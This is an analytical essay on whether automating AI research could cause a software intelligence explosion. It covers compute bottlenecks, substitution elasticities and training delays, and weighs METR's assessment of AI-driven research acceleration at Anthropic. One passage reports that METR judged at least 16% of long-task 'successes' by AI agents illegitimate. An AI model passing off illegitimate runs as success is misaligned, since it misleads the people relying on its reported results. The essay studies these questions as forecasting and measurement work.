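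Some measures of progress can become infinite without any extraordinary change in a system's intelligence. In the table, the chance of working for an hour without a mistake rises by three percentage points a year. If that continued, it would reach 100% after another four months, and the average time before a mistake would become infinite, even though the system would only have stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

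Ord thinks this applies to METR's time horizon, which behaves rather like an average time between failures. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, however long the task, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas. An accelerating time horizon is good evidence that AI is getting more reliable at those tasks, but using the curve to predict the date of superintelligence would be a mistake.

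The number of copies has the opposite weakness and can miss an explosion entirely. A developer that used every improvement to make its AI models more intelligent could run no more copies than before. Ord notes that models in which A is efficiency really describe an explosion of labour. He regards them as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent and would presumably do both.

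Efficiency can mislead in the other direction if it improves without making AI much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop can run even if only the narrow abilities improve. For broad abilities to accelerate too, they must keep benefiting enough from each gain in efficiency.

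If each 1% gain in efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2% but reduces the benefit that broad abilities get from further gains by 0.3%, efficiency accelerates while the growth of broad abilities slows. This could happen if AI needed slow, real-world data to improve at most jobs but could test new algorithms on its own. A company could then truthfully report that its software was improving faster every month, while its customers noticed progress slowing.

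## Computing power, training time and tasks that resist automation

The growth equation assumes that a larger workforce means faster progress and that nothing else is in short supply. A real AI company also needs chips to run experiments, months to train each new model, and data to train it on. If any of these stays scarce, millions of automated researchers could spend much of their time waiting for it.

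### How far labour can replace chips

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour and K the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. A common formula for the pace of research, Y, is:

Y = (0.5 L^p + 0.5 K^p)^(1/p)

The two 0.5s give labour and chips equal weight, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − p). If p is negative, L^p shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y can never exceed 0.5^(1/p), however many researchers there are. With an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1 and the speed-up is capped at 2 times. With an elasticity of 0.8, p is −0.25 and the cap is 16 times. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, which has no cap.

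The table shows the speed-up from more labour on the same chips.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | 250,000 | No cap |

A small difference in the elasticity has a large effect on the pace of research only when the workforce is huge. Doubling the labour makes research 1.39 times as fast if the elasticity is 0.8 and 1.41 times as fast if it is 1, a difference nobody could measure in a real company. But however much labour is added, an elasticity of 0.8 limits research to 16 times its original pace, while an elasticity of 1 sets no limit.

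The caps also depend on the weights. Ho and Whitfill estimate that chips account for two-thirds of research spending. If chips get that weight, an elasticity of 0.8 caps the speed-up at about 5 times instead of 16.

Progress could still come in a burst even if its speed were capped. In the earlier example, r is 1.5 and efficiency initially doubles every four months. If the pace jumped to a cap of 16 times its original rate, efficiency would rise 64-fold in about eight months, instead of the two years it would take at the original rate. By then the remaining ideas would be so much harder to find that progress would have slowed to its original rate.

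Even without a cap, an explosion isn't guaranteed. With an elasticity of 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's share of research is above 1. If labour's share is a third, r has to be above 3. This is why *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* divides r by three, which puts the effective returns below the threshold.

All these results assume that better software doesn't reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If it does, doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of automated researchers and the number of experiments that the same chips can run. Neither input is then fixed, and the ordinary threshold of r above 1 applies again, whatever the elasticity. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size or need experiments that grow along with the best models.

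### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the behaviour of AI companies. The elasticity measures how much a company that wants to keep its costs down will increase its chips per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to chips. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the rental price of chips.

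In the baseline model, research uses labour and raw computing power, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58. At that value, if the price of researchers doubles relative to chips, a company uses six times as many chips per researcher. Labour and chips would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion.

Their second model replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its frontier models, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more frontier-sized experiments.

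The two models can disagree this much because chips got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth but frontier models need 100 times as many calculations to train, a frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much. Suppose a company also spends a larger share of its research budget on chips. The baseline model implies that it is switching to chips because they have become cheap, whereas in the second model it is spending more because experiments have become more expensive and staff can't replace them.

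Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate, which they warn could be badly wrong, depends entirely on how staff numbers changed.

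The baseline estimate of 2.58 also depends on how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this check as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 would bring back a cap, at about 325 times with equal weights for 0.89. The margin of error around 0.89 includes 1.

One reason to take the second model seriously, despite its poor data, is that allowing for the size of frontier models completely changed the estimate. It shouldn't have changed much if only raw computing power mattered. I would still not treat either number as a measurement of the elasticity.

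### Gains that came with scale

Research on the sources of past progress gives another reason to think that chips matter. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for the innovations responsible. The researchers removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance.

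Most of the improvements were small. Together, all the improvements made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for untested innovations brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times the efficiency at one level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a gain of about 350 times. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more data, multiplies that by 3.7. In this reconstruction, training became about 3,400 times as efficient over the period, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together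 account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries may therefore have been just two, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could slow algorithmic progress substantially. For small training runs, they estimate a total algorithmic gain of perhaps 20 times, less than hardware improved over a similar period.

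The result depends on a very long extrapolation. The study's largest model had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and 2023 compute budgets were about a million times larger than those at the lower end of its experiments. The study also doesn't cover the recent gains from reinforcement learning. Even so, it supports the suspicion that past estimates of r are too high for a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing.

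Such a company could still find many improvements. A company with 2023's chips and 2012's algorithms would have gained a factor of several hundred as soon as it adopted the transformer. In an intelligence explosion, the stock of chips would be fixed but enormous. Automated researchers would be looking for methods that work well at that size, though nobody knows how many more there are.

Josephson reported in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the algorithmic advances that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. A method might even do worse than its rivals in small experiments and better only in large ones, so researchers who relied on small experiments would reject it.

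### Cheaper and better experiments

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the most detailed reply to these worries. Sceptics often rely on economists' estimates. For example, researchers at Epoch AI took an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which would cap AI progress at five or six times its present speed. Davidson objects that such estimates typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by many thousands. He adds that they measure the effect of more workers, whereas automated researchers would also be getting smarter and faster.

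Estimates of how much progress would speed up with smarter researchers are partly a matter of opinion. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times faster.

He also argues that researchers can learn from small experiments. As Forethought pointed out in its earlier analysis, OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' own work supports him, because they detected the transformer's growing advantage using tiny models. But predicting how a known design will scale is easier than finding out which of many new designs will perform best at full size.

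Better researchers could also choose better experiments. They could fix bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and compare each result with everything the company already knows. If a company's human researchers waste nine-tenths of their experimental computing power on badly chosen runs, perfect choices would make the same chips ten times as productive. That gain could happen only once, though, and nobody has measured how much computing power companies waste.

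Forethought raises another objection to the idea that progress needs frontier-sized experiments. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world could run fewer frontier-sized experiments. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

This would be strong evidence if measured algorithmic progress consisted of new discoveries. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a large part of it came from using existing discoveries at greater scale, and those gains would have continued even if discoveries had slowed. The number of researchers also grew during the decade, which may have made up for the scarcer experiments.

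Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. At the lower end, a thousand times as much labour would make progress about 10 times as fast, and no amount of labour could make it more than 32 times as fast. At the upper end, a thousand times as much labour would make progress 32 times as fast. He reaches this range largely by asking AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help, and by rejecting caps below 10 as implausible. His estimate is therefore an informed judgement about how research works, and he offers little data that would persuade someone who thinks a cap of 5 is plausible.

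He gives a 10–40% chance that software could make training at least 100,000 times more efficient in under a year without new chips. He thinks a less extreme explosion is more likely. In a later analysis with Tom Houlden, Forethought put the chance of more than three years of progress in under a year at about 60%, and of more than ten years at about 20%.

### Waiting for the next model

Frontier training runs can take three months or more. A discovery that works only in a newly trained model can't make the automated researchers better until the run ends. The earlier calculation with three-month loops showed that such a delay slows an explosion but doesn't necessarily prevent it, so it matters how much the loop can be shortened.

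Developers can get around the delay by continuing to improve a model after its main training. They can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for particular purposes, or give it better tools and instructions. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single such improvement often raised performance in particular areas of work by as much as using more than five times the training compute would have, and occasionally about 100 times. It's unclear whether these gains can keep adding up if the model isn't replaced.

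Companies could also use more efficient algorithms to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain to spend on a more capable model. Training runs last months partly because companies choose to make them long. Shorter runs become more attractive when progress is very fast, because a model that takes three months to train may be out of date by the day it is finished.

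Shortening training runs uses up efficiency gains that could have gone into making the models more capable. Suppose a company starts with a three-month run and cuts each run to two-thirds the length of the one before. All the runs together, however many there are, would take less than nine months. After five cuts, a run would last 12 days, but the company would have used up a 7.6-fold gain in efficiency.

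Training runs can't be shortened indefinitely, because some calculations in every run depend on the results of earlier ones. With more chips, a company can do more runs at once, but it still has to do these calculations in order. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress, or how much workarounds could help.

### Dividing research among a million workers

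Research similarly involves steps that must happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains the version of the growth model mentioned earlier, in which there is a limit to what a sudden surge of researchers can achieve. His example is a factory trying to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next.

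Besides research labour, his model includes what he calls parallelization technology, the tools that let researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is an example. The amount of research labour or the quality of these tools sets the pace, whichever is more limiting.

Suppose a company has 20 million automated researchers, but its tools allow only 100,000 of them to do useful work at a time. If better tools doubled that number every six months, it would take almost four years before all 20 million could do useful work. Adding another 20 million in the meantime would make no difference unless they helped improve the tools faster.

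Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If the tools improve at least as fast as the workforce grows, the usual predictions about an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

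Copies of an AI are easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and results immediately, but they also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that companies will eventually be able to make their AI systems more varied, but says today's systems are much less varied than a human team of the same size.

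So far this is a theory without measurements. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing at what group size extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point moves.

### Data and slow feedback

AI models have mostly learned from text on the internet and from examples of people doing tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human examples may also become less useful once AI systems are better at a task than the people demonstrating it.

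In mathematics and coding, developers have partly solved this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Much of AI research suits the same approach.

Experiments in biology are often slow, which limits how quickly an AI can learn from them. If a test takes one minute, an AI can learn from more than 1,400 tests in a row in a day. If each test requires growing cells for a month, it can learn from only 12 in a row in a year. Running many tests side by side produces more data, but it doesn't let the AI use the result of one test to design the next. Physical tests also cost more than tests run on a computer, and their results are often harder to interpret.

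A shortage of data is therefore more likely to make an intelligence explosion uneven than to stop it. AI systems could become far better at AI research and mathematics while improving slowly at medicine. That would still be a software intelligence explosion, but superintelligence requires ability across many fields and might take much longer.

### Tasks that only people can do

Under the formula for partial automation, the maximum speed-up is one divided by the share of work left to people. If that share started at 10% and halved every six months, the maximum would rise from 10-fold to 20-fold after six months and 40-fold after a year. If the share stopped falling at 5%, the maximum would stay at 20-fold.

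The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth equation) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Companies measure the first two far more often than the third. A report that AI does 95% of the tasks is therefore weak evidence about the speed of research unless it also describes the other 5%.

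Bottlenecks in one field may matter less if AI is improving several fields at once. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network in which progress in one kind of research helps the others. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more automated researchers. There is also an economic loop, because AI that raises output brings in money for more research.

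Two feedback loops that would each fade on their own can grow when they are linked. Suppose each unit of progress in software leads to 0.7 further units in software and 0.4 in hardware, and each unit in hardware leads to 0.7 in hardware and 0.4 in software. On its own, either loop fades from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49. When the loops are linked, each field gets 0.7 units from its own progress and 0.4 from the other's, so both grow from 1 to 1.1 to 1.21. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* states the general condition in terms of money: growth is explosive when a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

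In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues find that automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't change this result if AI takes them over fast enough. They derive this condition from theory, which doesn't show whether AI will meet it.

The linked loops also weaken the argument from scarce chips, since the stock of chips would no longer be fixed. But factories take years to build, so the extra chips would come too late for an explosion that lasts only months. Six years to an explosion is very fast by the standards of economic history, but a shortage of chips could still hold software back for several of those years.

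### Which bottlenecks have the best evidence

The evidence is best for computing power. Company data and controlled experiments both give some reason to think that progress would be slower on a fixed stock of chips, although the baseline estimate from the company data suggests that it wouldn't be. Neither source shows how much slower progress would be.

Slow physical feedback has the next strongest evidence. The contrast between mathematics and biology is easy to see, but it is better evidence about how widely AI's abilities will spread than about AI research itself. Training time is third, because the length of training runs is well known but its effect on the feedback loop is not. Current AI systems clearly fail at some research tasks, but there are no good data on which failures will last, so the evidence for a lasting human bottleneck is weaker still. The limits on parallel work have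 the least evidence, because almost nobody has tried to measure them.

This order reflects how much evidence there is on each bottleneck, and the least studied one could turn out to be the most important. Several could also act together. For example, a company might solve its shortage of experiments and then find that its agents were duplicating each other's work.

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, chips for experiments and chips for running automated researchers. These figures would replace the assumption that research always uses a third as much computing power as training. Companies could learn more by recording how often the method that does best in a small experiment also does best at full size. If small experiments remained a reliable guide to the best methods as models grew, the argument that computing power sets a hard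 limit would be much weaker.

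## Whether AI has already sped up AI research

AI systems now do a large part of the research at AI companies, so these companies should already be running into some of these bottlenecks. To check, we need to measure both how much of the work AI does and how fast AI improves as a result, because AI can take over much more of the work without progress speeding up.

### How much of the research AI does

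Anthropic publishes the most figures on whether AI has sped up AI research. Besides the share of code that Claude writes, which passed 80% by May 2026, the company tracks how much code its engineers merge. It reports that this amount stayed constant from 2021 to 2024. The amount began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

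Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modeled what the eightfold figure implies for research. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of his models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree. It is easy to doubt that the new code is as concise, since agents can easily add extra lines.

In September, Anthropic also published an index of how far it had automated its own research. The share of work led by Claude rose from about 1% in March to about 26% in August. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Benjamin Todd extrapolated from this data that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that research would plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. A few months of data is a weak basis for projecting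 that far ahead, especially if Anthropic handed over the easiest work first.

The 26% is also a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast, according to the formula for partial automation. The speed-up could be much larger if Claude also helped with the work that people led.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday shows how heavily its researchers use agents. But an agent can spend a workday on a hopeless idea, so the figure doesn't show how much useful research gets done.

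In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents thought AI made them three times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that the gain in value had been 1.3 times a year earlier, and expected it to be 2.5 times a year later. METR gave reasons to suspect that even these estimates were too high.

Surveys inside AI companies have had similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

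Experiments can measure AI's effect without relying on people's impressions. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This speed-up is relative to working with Opus 4.6, so the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. But the task suits AI unusually well, because anyone can check the result by timing the script.

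### Tasks without a clear answer

METR updated its measurements of AI abilities on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially.

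The models did much worse when a task required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of those evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

The failure to design useful evaluations is particularly relevant because AI companies have to do this work themselves. It is hard to train models for this work with reinforcement learning, because someone must decide what is worth measuring and no program can check whether that decision was right. Choosing a research direction is also hard to train this way, because success may take months to confirm.

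Even when a program can check the answer, a high score can overstate how much usable work AI does. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes a May report in which METR estimated that the best public models could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours for the task length. At an 80% success rate, the task length fell to about an hour and a half. METR also reviewed the runs that counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. A company using such runs would have to find out which ones to reject.

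### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast AI is improving as a result comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use.

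Anthropic gave METR internal measurements from training and scores for unreleased models, but METR had to request each item, and the company declined a few requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of Anthropic's AI for the analysis.

*METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of METR's assessment, explains that METR defines "acceleration" as the ratio of two growth rates. If an index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the acceleration is 2. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the calculation uses logarithms. Something that used to triple every year has to grow ninefold a year for an acceleration of 2, since growing ninefold means tripling twice.

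METR compares the current growth rate with the rate before the trend changed and with the rate Anthropic would have now if it couldn't use AI. In one of its invented examples, a quantity that used to double every year now grows ninefold, and would triple without AI. Its growth is about 3.2 times as fast as before, but only twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR can observe the past and current rates, but it has to guess the rate without AI.

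The main public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI. METR plotted each model's score against its date and compared the slope before and after October 2025. To put unreleased models on the same timeline, it used the day each one became available to most Anthropic employees. The slope was 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 afterward, a 1.9-fold increase (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

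The confidence interval leaves out a lot of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models to include. Any index that combines benchmarks also needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Under other assumptions, the acceleration ranges from 1.1 times (hardly any) to 2.9 times. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

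When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

The benchmarks are also becoming saturated. The best models already answer nearly every question correctly, so the differences between them depend on a few that are hard or badly written.

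METR also relied on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 times or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them. They were less sure that progress had sped up as much on broader, less clearly defined tasks.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

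Anthropic used more computing power throughout this period, but this could help explain the increase from 15 index points a year to 29 only if compute grew faster after October 2025 than before. The earlier trend already includes the effect of steady growth. For example, if training compute grew fourfold every year in both periods, and each doubling added roughly 4.5 points, compute would have added about 9 points a year both before and after October 2025, which would explain none of the increase.

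Anthropic told METR how much training compute it used for each part of model development, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If this means 80% of the extra 14 points a year, AI now adds about 11 points a year, and the index would rise by about 18 points a year without it. AI's share of all the extra progress since October 2025 is probably lower, because METR thinks other factors contributed a lot at first.

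The public evidence for the 80% is thin. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments when an idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another said that hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but METR considers the polls very loose evidence.

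The most specific criticism, in Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), concerns compute for experiments, not training. If AI lets researchers produce ideas faster, the company has a strong reason to give them more compute to test those ideas. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI would then come from the extra compute.

Tadepalli borrows a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive and the company also quadruples the compute for experiments. Progress becomes four times as fast, but it would be only 2.1 times as fast without the extra compute. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by this 55% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, so Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

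He assumes that a company would expand its experiments as much as AI increases its researchers' output. This may overstate the expansion if chips are scarce, because every chip moved to experiments must come from training or from serving customers. AI's share would then be closer to METR's figure.

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic would never have run the extra experiments without AI, it's reasonable to credit AI with the whole gain. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen on a roughly fixed stock of chips, and Tadepalli's calculation is more useful for judging how strong the feedback would be in that case because it removes the contribution of extra compute.

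### What outsiders can't check

METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and the public version is a redacted summary. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

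According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a plausible reason to hide a training method, but it's less clear why it would prevent Anthropic from publishing a rough estimate of how quickly its algorithms are improving.

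METR disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and did so later in November. It could gain if investors believed that its AI was accelerating, but it also had reasons to play this down, since faster progress could bring stricter safety requirements. Its earlier statements were fairly cautious. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from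 one of the private report's indicators.

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, so the share sale is not a strong reason to reject its estimate. The larger problem is that readers can't examine the evidence behind the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration.

### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Automation, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

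In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. She didn't work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted version, but she argues that its two main conclusions match the two conditions: the pace of progress has roughly doubled, and AI is probably the main reason it's still this fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of those models causing a catastrophe was low.

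Cotra's argument is stronger on the cause than on the rate. The policy only requires automation to be a plausible cause, which it would be even if Tadepalli's lower figure were correct. But the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a relatively slow period for Anthropic. A faster baseline would reduce the acceleration, and the estimate that includes all developers is only 1.4 times. The threshold may still have been met, because the policy also counts progress the company expects, but METR's index alone doesn't establish that.

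### Cotra's route to superintelligence within a year

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in researchers' output, because progress comes from training compute as well as better software. Suppose compute used to add 5 points a year to the index and software added 10. If compute still adds 5, software must add 25 for the total to double to 30, which is 2.5 times its earlier rate. If compute and software each used to add half, software progress has to be 3 times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5–3 times, which she widens to 2–3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

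Software progress depends on compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two are equally important, progress is proportional to the square root of labour when compute stays the same. Making progress 2–3 times as fast then takes 4–9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She notes that this estimate is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported, though she thinks the true figure could be much higher or lower.

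Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This is a larger gain than giving each researcher the output of a ten-person team, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a similar definition and considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely at Anthropic.

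For superintelligence to arrive within a year, the acceleration also has to compound, with better models speeding up researchers, who then produce better models even faster. Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. A simple calculation, separate from hers, shows how strong the compounding would have to be.

If the index is rising by 29 points a year in October 2026, and the pace doubles every time models gain n points, the pace becomes infinite after n/(29 × ln 2) years, or about n/20 years. In the past year, models gained about 29 points while the pace roughly doubled. If n is 29, the pace becomes infinite after about 17 months. For that to happen within a year, n has to be about 20 or less.

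| Months after October 2026 | Pace returns to 15 points a year | Pace stays at 29 points a year | Pace doubles every 29 points | Pace doubles every 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| 9 | 11 | 22 | 31 | 40 |
| 12 | 15 | 29 | 49 | No finite value |

The table gives the points gained since October 2026. Superintelligence could arrive before the score becomes infinite, but nobody knows how many points it would take. An n of 20 isn't absurd, because METR thinks AI's contribution grew during the year, and the most recent gains may have raised the pace more than average.

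Ideas also keep getting harder to find, which makes it harder for AI's speedup of research to compound. Suppose software efficiency used to triple every year and now grows 2.5 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, or nearly 16-fold a year. With returns to research of 1.5, the extra progress makes further discoveries about three times as hard to find after a year. If labour contributes only in proportion to its square root, AI's boost to labour must grow ninefold in that year just to keep progress at the new rate, or 27-fold if returns are 1.

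Staff estimates at Anthropic rose from about 4 times in April to 12 times in October. Tripling every six months equals ninefold growth a year. If returns are 1.5, that would only maintain the faster pace. The two figures come from loose surveys that may have asked different questions, and faster growth in compute for experiments would reduce the labour needed. Even so, Cotra's extrapolation works only if AI raises researchers' productivity faster than the problems get harder.

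### One-off gain, steeper exponential or explosion

A one-off gain could still explain part of the doubling. Anthropic's slow period before October 2025 may make the later increase look too large, and there may also have been a single jump when the company introduced Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace was unchanged apart from that jump. He thinks the newer unreleased models rule this out because scores kept rising quickly. Including those models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

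With those extra models, the change looks more likely to last, but a year is too short to show for how long. If researchers adopted coding agents and the agents then stopped improving, progress would speed up at first, then slow again as the remaining discoveries got harder. For about a year, this could look much like a permanently steeper trend.

A steeper exponential fits the public data with the fewest extra assumptions. A straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in efficiency, and in METR's main analysis the index follows one straight line and then a steeper one. An explosion would require the line to keep bending upwards, and a single increase in slope can't show whether better models will make that happen.

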